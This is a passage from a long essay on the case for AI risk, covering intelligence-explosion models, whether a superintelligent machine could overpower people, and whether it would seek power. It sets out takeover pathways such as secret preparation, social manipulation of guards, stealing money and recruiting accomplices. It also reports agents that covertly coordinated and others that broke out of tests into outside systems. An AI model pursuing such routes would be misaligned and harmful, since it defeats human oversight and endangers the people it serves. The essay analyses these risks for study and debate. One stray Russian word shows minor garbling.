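Witkin quotes METR's own list of similar gaps in its original tasks. None of the tasks involved working with or against another agent, few penalised a single mistake, and the environment usually stayed the same unless the model changed it. Time horizons and theorems therefore do little to test Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail when conditions keep changing. They also don't test the physical and social skills that Mitchell emphasised. When Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, it didn't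 have to pick up an unfamiliar object or persuade anyone who stood to lose by agreeing.

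## Whether machines could improve themselves far beyond human level

Machines have overtaken people at one skill after another, but their progress could still stop a little above human level. Airliners got much faster every decade until about 1960 and have barely got faster since. I. J. Good expected machine intelligence to improve faster and faster instead, because a machine that is capable enough at engineering can work on its own successor, which an airliner cannot do.

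### Good's argument and Chalmers's reconstruction

Good (1962) wrote that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the cost, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. He suggested that they could then teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

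His better-known paper makes the argument without the lizard. Suppose M1 is the best machine people can design, and it is better at designing machines than they are. Then it can design a machine better than any that people can design, including M1 itself. By the same reasoning, this new machine, M2, can design a better one, M3, and so on.

The argument requires M1 to be better at design than all the people who built it working together. A machine that is better than any single engineer might still be worse than a laboratory of two thousand. The argument also doesn't establish how large each improvement would be.

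Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as three premises that a critic could attack separately:

- There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
- If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

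By "soon" he meant within decades, provided that no disaster, ban or loss of interest gets in the way. He defended the second premise by asking how the first AI would be created. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. If the first AI is a program or a trained network, however, engineers can nearly always improve the method that produced it.

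The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which is that whenever intelligence goes up, the ability to design intelligent machines goes up at least in proportion. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If instead a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

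Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He argued that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet that difference produced the computer instead of nothing. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over dozens of generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability. Both replies seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little historical support.

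Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It needs one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Without that link, programming ability might improve rapidly while the ability to make peace or win a war did not. But he thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue.

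### The growth equation

Researchers often describe this feedback loop with one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the machine's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains.

- If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed of improvement. Ability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.
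- If r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed. Ability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest.
- If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. The percentage growth rises too, and A reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

The table starts with A at 1 and sets k to 1 per year.

| Years | A if r = 0.8 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
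| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

A small gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ (k × A^r). Adding up these times from A = 1 to infinity gives the time until the singularity, 1 ÷ (k × (r − 1)), which is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 years. In the last column, the first doubling takes just under eight months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 5 years.

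In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population, and it predicted an infinite number of people in 2026. The curve had described the past reasonably well, but birth rates fell, and there are now about eight billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*) doubts that anyone in the field expects real machines to follow such a curve to infinity. Its defenders claim only that it could fit for a while, but that could still matter a great deal. If something capped A at 1,000, the last column could be accurate for more than three and a half years before it went wrong.

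The first row of the table shows how hard it would be to measure r after only a year. Three scenarios that lead to very different futures are then at 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1, and no existing measure of AI ability is precise enough to separate them with confidence.

### Where r comes from

To work out r, Ord starts with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

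L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers produces only 62% more progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate the same team can achieve by 29%.

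When people do the research, better technology doesn't automatically create more researchers. With AI it might. Let A be the efficiency of the software and C the available computing power. A program that needs half as much computing per researcher lets the same computers run twice as many, so L = C × A. Put that into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, k, and we get the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. r is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which means the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. The values used here, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, give r = 1.2, as in the table.

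Ord points out that in this scenario the researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since machines could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

People disagree about whether copies of a program count as extra researchers. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and a co-author assume they do. The co-author imagines duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. A reader objected that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. That is a good reason not to set λ near 1, but λ could still be greater than β.

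Attempts to measure the returns to research have not settled whether self-improvement would fizzle out or lead to explosive growth. For software that solves linear programming problems, a standard kind of optimisation, the exchange about the paper gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.82 to 2.42 for a related measure. The dividing line between the two outcomes is again 1, so the interval includes both.

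### The time each generation takes

The growth equation assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to finish a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time", and including it changes the mathematics more than one might expect.

If r is again 1.2 but a new generation arrives only once a year, with ability constant in between, A is about 76 after five years instead of infinite. When the loop has a fixed length, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Ability can therefore grow at an accelerating percentage rate forever without reaching a singularity.

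For machines to improve without limit in a finite time, the time each generation takes must shrink quickly towards zero. In a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, machines take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Shrinking times aren't enough if they shrink too slowly. If the second generation took half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total time would still grow without limit. But if generations shorten fast enough, each one needs to add only a fixed amount of improvement.

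Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model inside stayed the same. Better methods for the main training run take months to have an effect, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate as AI took over the research, settle into a fast but steady exponential once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off.

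This result counts strongly against a mathematical singularity but only weakly against the worry that made people interested in it. Ord notes that even a tenfold speedup in research from automation would produce a decade of progress every year.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad first argues that such an extraordinary prediction needs extraordinary evidence, and that a few suggestive considerations aren't enough. He is right that Bostrom's numbers need that much evidence, but a prediction of ten years' progress in one year would need less.

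His second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. His example closest to AI is computer chips. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent more money and employed more people while research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

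That example supports his opponents' case more than his own. Capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is only a little over four doublings. So each doubling of capacity required about 15% more research effort. If twice the capacity had meant twice as many researchers, as it might with AI, research effort would have grown far faster than needed. Thorstad can answer that chip research also takes factories and equipment, which more automated researchers alone would not supply.

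This leads to his point that a single bottleneck is enough to prevent an endless explosion. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Someone still has to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. But a bottleneck like this could still allow a tenfold speed-up first.

The fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and each new factory costs billions of dollars. All growth must stop somewhere, but not necessarily near human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data centre uses millions of times as much. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence. Something other than physics could still limit machines,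 such as a lack of data on skills that nobody can put into words.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

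Progress in chess programs looks linear partly because ratings are logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Ord notes that the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. The argument holds up better for weather forecasts, because people care about the accuracy itself, and measuring it on a different scale wouldn't give them another day's warning.

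François Chollet made a broader objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that no human brain has designed a mind more intelligent than itself. In his view, inventions come from civilisation as a whole, with billions of people building on each other's work, so a single clever machine would achieve little alone. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he thought science had progressed at a roughly steady pace despite exponential growth in the resources devoted to it.

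Chollet's comparison with science is useful, but science has an unusually slow feedback loop. It takes about 25 years to raise and educate a physicist, and nobody can copy one. If machines could do a physicist's work, thousands of copies could start the same day and build on each other's results. They would still have to wait for experiments, so the comparison is strongest where progress depends more on experiments than on thought.

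### A more modest claim

*Rebooting the singularity* argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong version and much easier to defend. In assessing the philosophers' criticisms, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly produce rapid changes that matter for safety.

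This looks like the best reading of the arguments. Thorstad's reasons apply to growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Machines could also surpass people without an explosion if human engineers kept improving them. An explosion would matter because it would leave people less time to notice problems and respond.

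### Evidence from 2026

AI research involves choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues noted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing benchmarks mainly covered the programming involved and that evidence for a feedback loop was limited.

AI already does much of that programming. Chan and colleagues report that it generates half of the new code at Google, and they quote Dario Amodei saying that some of the strongest engineers he has met hand over almost all their coding to it. AI's share of the code doesn't measure how much faster research goes, because people still have to check the code, fit it into their work and decide what to try next. OpenAI's agents also do other research work, such as monitoring training runs. Between March and October, they doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours,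 but that result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI's own earlier work.

Even a clear acceleration in AI progress can come from a one-off change rather than repeated self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that progress sped up around 2024 on three of four measures of ability. Two straight lines fitted these three measures best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, which starts with a sudden jump and then climbs two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well. The data therefore fit a one-off change in training methods at least as well as continuing self-improvement. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools, showed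 no acceleration.

A machine that improves itself by changing its own design needs to check which changes worked. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that although more resources speed up the search for improvements, the search becomes self-improvement only if its test measures genuine capability. Agents that selected their successors for high scores on SWE-bench Verified might have produced models that were better at remembering the answers.

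### Computing bottlenecks and dates

The derivation of r assumes that computers are needed only to run the automated researchers, but AI research also needs computers for experiments. A laboratory that can afford 100 large training experiments a year will get 100 results, even if its automated staff propose a million. If most ideas need a large experiment, adding researchers soon stops helping, and λ falls towards zero.

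Better researchers could get more from the same computers by choosing experiments well or by learning from small ones. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. They conclude that some acceleration is plausible, but that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could reduce it.

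The leaders of two companies trying to build an automated AI researcher expect one soon. According to Chan and colleagues, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects one by 2028, and Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". If scarce computers hold up the research, its effects would come later. AI researchers used to predict a much longer wait for human-level AI, which is a different milestone. In a 2016 survey that Thorstad cites, the median estimate was a 50% chance that it would arrive within 40 years.

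Yudkowsky, like Good, got his date wrong. In 1996 he predicted a singularity by 2021, a forecast he later dropped. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, a prediction that now looks much riskier than it did then.

Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which could give an early sign of whether a feedback loop has started. If automated researchers cut the time needed to produce a better model from months to weeks, and the next model shortens it again, self-improvement is speeding up. If automated researchers write ten times as much code but the next model takes just as long and is no bigger an advance, something other than writing code is limiting progress.

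## Whether greater intelligence would be enough to overpower people

Proving the Riemann hypothesis gave Claude no control over anyone. To turn ability into control, a machine would need other people's computers, money, weapons or loyalty. The argument's third claim is that a machine more able than people could get these if it tried. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, says that systems emerging from a loop of self-improvement could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The article adds that many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested.

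### People and gorillas

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, although gorillas are far stronger. He argued that the fate of people could come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that such a machine could even be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

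The comparison shows that muscle isn't decisive, but it overstates the importance of individual intelligence. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people there knew how to prepare safely. The explorers were as intelligent as the local people but lacked their thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time it was rare and dominated very little.

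So intelligence seems to bring power when those who have it can store knowledge and work together. This complicates the comparison but doesn't make it reassuring, because a language model starts with much of what people have written down.

Gorillas also didn't build people and can't inspect their brains or cut off their food. Human dominance over other living things is incomplete. People have never managed to get rid of rats, and in 2020 a virus, which has no brain, shut down much of the world economy.

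### Bostrom's six abilities

Bostrom listed six abilities that a machine could use to gain control. The last column of the table adds what each would require besides thinking.

| Ability | Use in gaining control | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Strengthens the other five | Computers for training and experiments |
| Strategy | Overcoming intelligent opponents | Accurate information about them |
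| Social manipulation | Recruiting supporters, or talking guards into releasing it | People who will listen and act |
| Hacking | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure | A network connection and flaws in other people's software |
| Technological research | Making weapons and surveillance systems | Laboratories, materials and factories |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence | Customers and a way to get paid |

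A machine that excelled at one of these skills could use it to make up for weakness in another. For example, it could steal money and pay a laboratory to do experiments, and the staff wouldn't need to know who their client was. Bostrom imagined a takeover in four phases. Engineers build a system that still depends on them, and it becomes better than they are at improving itself. It then prepares in secret and acts openly once resistance is hopeless.

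His final phase relies on weapons that nobody has built, such as swarms of tiny robots, though he offered them only as an illustration. The secret phase is harder to assess. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan has a 35% chance of going unnoticed. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* asks for this kind of scrutiny of the pathways to catastrophe, and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

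### Speed, copies and coordination

A machine would have some advantages that no person has, however clever. If it worked 50 times as fast as a person, it would do a year's work in about a week. Training a model is expensive but copying it is cheap, so an owner or thief with enough computers could run 10,000 copies, which together would do 10,000 years' work in that week.

Copies can also coordinate. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately but found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared their discoveries. Human conspiracies often fail because a member gets frightened or greedy and talks. Copies of one model might be less likely to betray each other, though identical weights don't guarantee identical aims. For example, two copies told to win the same game of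 chess are opponents. Copies would also share weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all.

These advantages partly answer the point that a machine could beat every person separately and still lose to eight billion people together. They don't answer it completely, because every copy needs a computer to run on.

### Clever people who do not rule

If intelligence brought power, one would expect the most intelligent people to be in charge. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) tested a similar idea using military test results for 1.3 million Swedish men. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, other personal traits and height. But more than a hundred times as many managers had a better combination and never got such a job. Luck, ambition and connections evidently matter a lot.

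This is good evidence about differences between people, which are small compared with the difference between people and gorillas. The cleverest person in Sweden can't work 50 times as fast as the prime minister or be in 10,000 places at once. A ruler can also hire clever people, whose ideas then mostly serve the ruler. The dispute is about whether a ruler could keep a much more able machine in that position.

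### Experiments and forecasts

Faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as cell growth. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. Testing it on people and starting to manufacture it took most of the rest of the year. A machine that could produce the design in a second would have saved only those few days. Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics make a similar point about the economy, where even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

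The objection is strong for medicine and new weapons. It is weaker for hacking, where an attacker finds out at once whether an attempt worked, and for persuasion, which requires no new science. A better researcher can also make more use of published results.

Some things are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately then adds only about 20 days of useful forecasts, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. A millionfold improvement adds about 40 days. Politics and wars may be no easier to forecast. *The Power of Intelligence* examines the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, and considers a mind that has any amount of memory and computing power but must still obey the laws of physics.

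The difficulty of predicting the future counts heavily against stories in which a machine plans every move of a takeover years ahead. But a machine could do without long forecasts if it noticed changes and reacted to them faster than its opponents, who can't see far ahead either.

### Electricity, chips and people

Floridi, a philosopher, adds that machines succeed because people arrange the world to suit them. *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (Floridi, 2016) gives the example of the industrial robot, which builds cars only inside a factory designed around it. He also remarked that his robot vacuum cleaner would never book itself a holiday with his credit card, but an AI agent with access to a browser can make such a booking. People have kept making the world friendlier to machines by putting banks, shops and power stations online, and every such change also gives a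 hostile machine more systems it could use.

Hardware is a harder limit to overcome. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about one terabyte at two bytes per weight, so a thief could carry it away on a single disk. But running it would take at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus electricity and cooling. People make the chips and maintain the power lines, which they can also cut.

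A machine that killed everyone today would soon stop working, so a capable machine would have a reason not to kill people while it needed them. But needing people would not stop it from controlling them. Kings have always depended on the farmers they ruled, and the machines Butler imagined ruled the people who fed and repaired them.

A machine also would not have to fight all of humanity at once. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. The Spanish then conquered the empire with the help of smallpox, a recent civil war and many local allies, who had their own reasons for joining. Pizarro wasn't more intelligent than the Incas, so the conquest is weak evidence about intelligence, but it shows that a small force can win by exploiting its opponents' divisions. A machine might likewise find people willing to protect its data centres for money or advantage.

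### The power people give to machines

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that "superintelligence" is incoherent as people usually conceive it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to replace the slippery idea of intelligence with capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it.

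A system's capability and its power can vary independently. A forecasting program that only prints its answers может have great capability but almost no power. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for automating the launch of nuclear weapons, had potentially enormous power despite very little capability. On this view, people decide how much power a system gets, so machines can become far more capable while people and organisations stay in control. More and more human work would consist of supervising AI.

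In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan also says that AI will transform the world over decades, not months or years, because so many bottlenecks lie between its capabilities and their effects.

Some warnings don't explain how greater intelligence would give machines greater power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked in November 2026 how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. If the entities are already more powerful, people have already lost, so the argument needs to show how a more capable machine would become more powerful in the first place.

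But a machine doesn't need people to give it power if it can take it. Hacking and persuasion are ways to get access that nobody meant to grant, so being capable of them is close to having power.

Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way towards this point. Their latest statement, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), responds to cases in which agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems. They admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now think it plausible that agents will help attackers more than defenders there, and they call for urgent action.

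They still deny that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They think safety researchers assume an endless list of dangers, and that it is more sensible to identify specific ones, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and defend against each. They are cautiously optimistic that methods of controlling agents can keep up if companies invest in them. They also note that the agents were bad at covering their tracks and that people noticed them long before any did serious harm, which supports their expectation that change will be gradual and leave time to react.

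The admission about precautions weakens the original argument more than they seem to acknowledge. If people keep control only as long as companies take care, then evidence that companies don't take care is evidence that people may lose control. Their programme of specific defences is still sensible, and it would help no matter who is right about superintelligence.

### Experiments on persuasion

Researchers have tested persuasion more directly than most of the other abilities Bostrom lists. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated online with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it did about as well as people.

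In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus. Participants went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. They earned less when Claude steered them towards wrong answers.

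*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on political persuasion by AI. Almost 77,000 British adults took part in conversations with 19 models, covering 707 issues. The most persuasive setup shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual made little difference, contrary to what Salvi's much smaller study suggests. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

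Before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues had chatbots discuss the candidates with voters (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

These are large effects for a single conversation, and the models are old by late-2026 standards. But the participants had agreed to take part and had little to lose. Rating a candidate 4 points more warmly doesn't show that someone would change their vote, let alone give an AI control of a data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The quiz is some evidence against that prediction, but it involved only small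 sums of money and compared AI with persuaders who weren't trained professionals.

A machine looking for an accomplice doesn't need to be very persuasive on average, since one employee with the right access might be enough. But each failed attempt risks exposing it. Suppose one approach in 1,000 succeeds and one in 100 leads someone to raise the alarm. The machine then has only about a 9% chance of finding an accomplice before someone reports it. Failed attempts at a proof carry no such risk, so a machine's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well it could conspire with people.

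### Defenders with machines of their own

People would also have AI on their side. A critic in Persuasion argues that a system able to design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine, perhaps one that works against all such viruses. Rendall and colleagues discuss the fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines or build a perfect missile shield. They report James Fearon's reply that even a superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures. Others think spies would soon copy any advantage.

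How well machines could defend people against other machines depends on the weapon. Software companies can send out a fix within hours, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to billions of people while the virus spreads by itself. Against a virus, defenders who were only as good at design as the attackers would therefore fall behind. The defending machines would also have to be reliable. If one company's model runs both the attack and the defence, the copies might fail in the same way or cooperate with each other, so it would be safer to use systems with different origins.

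### METR's judgement of current models

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims that their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

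The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also starts from capability. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it lists among its limitations the possibility that they are stronger than the company believes. This is better evidence about current machines than any comparison with gorillas, and it favours the sceptics for now. But it will become outdated as models improve, and METR's measurements show the length of software tasks that models can complete doubling every few months. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they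 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

### Losing power without a fight

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes between AI systems gaining power and people losing it, which talk of a takeover treats as one. He asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second.

Machines can gain power without people losing any, so greater intelligence wouldn't automatically be enough to overpower people. A machine that runs an irrigation system gains power over the water, and the farmers may also gain power because they can grow more. They lose power over the machine's decisions only if they can no longer overrule it. People can also become less able to do things for themselves without being ruled by anything, as when a whole town forgets how to farm. A loss of power that people can reverse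 also differs from a permanent one. In this argument, disempowerment means that people lose control over their collective future, which could happen by force or by consent.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and then criticises two accounts from 2025 of how machines could overpower people without force. The first, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues), describes a series of changes, none of which looks like a surrender on its own. It starts with the economy, where machines replace workers and then managers. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and governments rely on AI to run the state. Governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. A state that got its labour, revenue and defence from machines would have less reason to listen.

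Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account emphasises accumulated damage rather than the replacement of people. In this account, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited harm, but together they weaken institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Jedlička objects that people in these scenarios put up hardly any opposition as they head towards catastrophe. Both accounts include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but leave out the kind that slows things down, such as strikes, protests, new laws and refusal to use a technology. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the machines arrive. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

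Jedlička is right that history rarely follows a smooth curve, which makes both scenarios less likely to unfold as written. But resistance has to come in time. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and voters have less influence once a government can do without their taxes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, people will have the most leverage early on, when the losses still look small. Jedlička's own list of social forces includes "lock-in", in which early choices become too hard to reverse. A company or country that chose to keep people in charge might also fall behind competitors that didn't, so putting people back in charge could take an agreement among all of them.

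## Whether an intelligent machine would seek power

A machine that could overpower people might never try. Chess programs have been better than every human player for about two decades, and none has tried to do anything other than play chess.

### Machines that want nothing

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told people to relax in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions and a deep understanding of people, and that machine learning can teach a computer to recognise cats without giving it any intentions. He thought the Roomba had perhaps more volition than any other robot. It finds its way around furniture and circles a dirty patch until the patch is clean, but it doesn't know that houses exist and treats a person like any other obstacle.

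Searle made a more philosophical version of the objection in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Hibbard (2014) quotes the main passage in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. Searle accepts that it doesn't matter whether a computer that flies aeroplanes is conscious. But he says that anyone who fears a "maliciously motivated superintelligence" is fearing real malice, which requires consciousness.

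Hibbard replies that the danger is in what a machine does, and that a driverless car can run someone over whatever its inner life is like. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* gives the example of Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty trading software that had no ill will toward anyone. MIRI also imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would care which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about, not whether it really wants to win.

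MIRI quotes Stuart Russell's explanation of how a machine could cause harm simply by making good decisions. If its objective includes only some of the things people care about, the machine will often push the others to extreme values. A machine told only to shorten ambulance journeys might close the roads to everyone else.

This is a good answer to Searle, and Brooks's Roomba example illustrates it. A machine that can't tell people from furniture is harmless if it is a small vacuum cleaner, but not if it runs a power grid. The answer doesn't explain, though, why a machine's goal should lead it to seek power in particular.

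Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador think an intelligent machine wouldn't seek power. In their Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our ancestors were violent primates who used their intelligence to dominate. Orangutans are intelligent and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy. Machines never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. LeCun and Zador are probably right about instincts, but people also do many things without an instinct for them, such as filing tax returns, because doing so helps them get something else.

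### Intelligence and goals

An older, more hopeful view is that better reasoning leads to better morals. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does wrong, and Kant thought the moral law binds every rational being. If they were right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might work out for itself that it should not enslave anyone.

Bostrom denies that intelligence guarantees this. His "orthogonality thesis" is that an agent's intelligence is independent of its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

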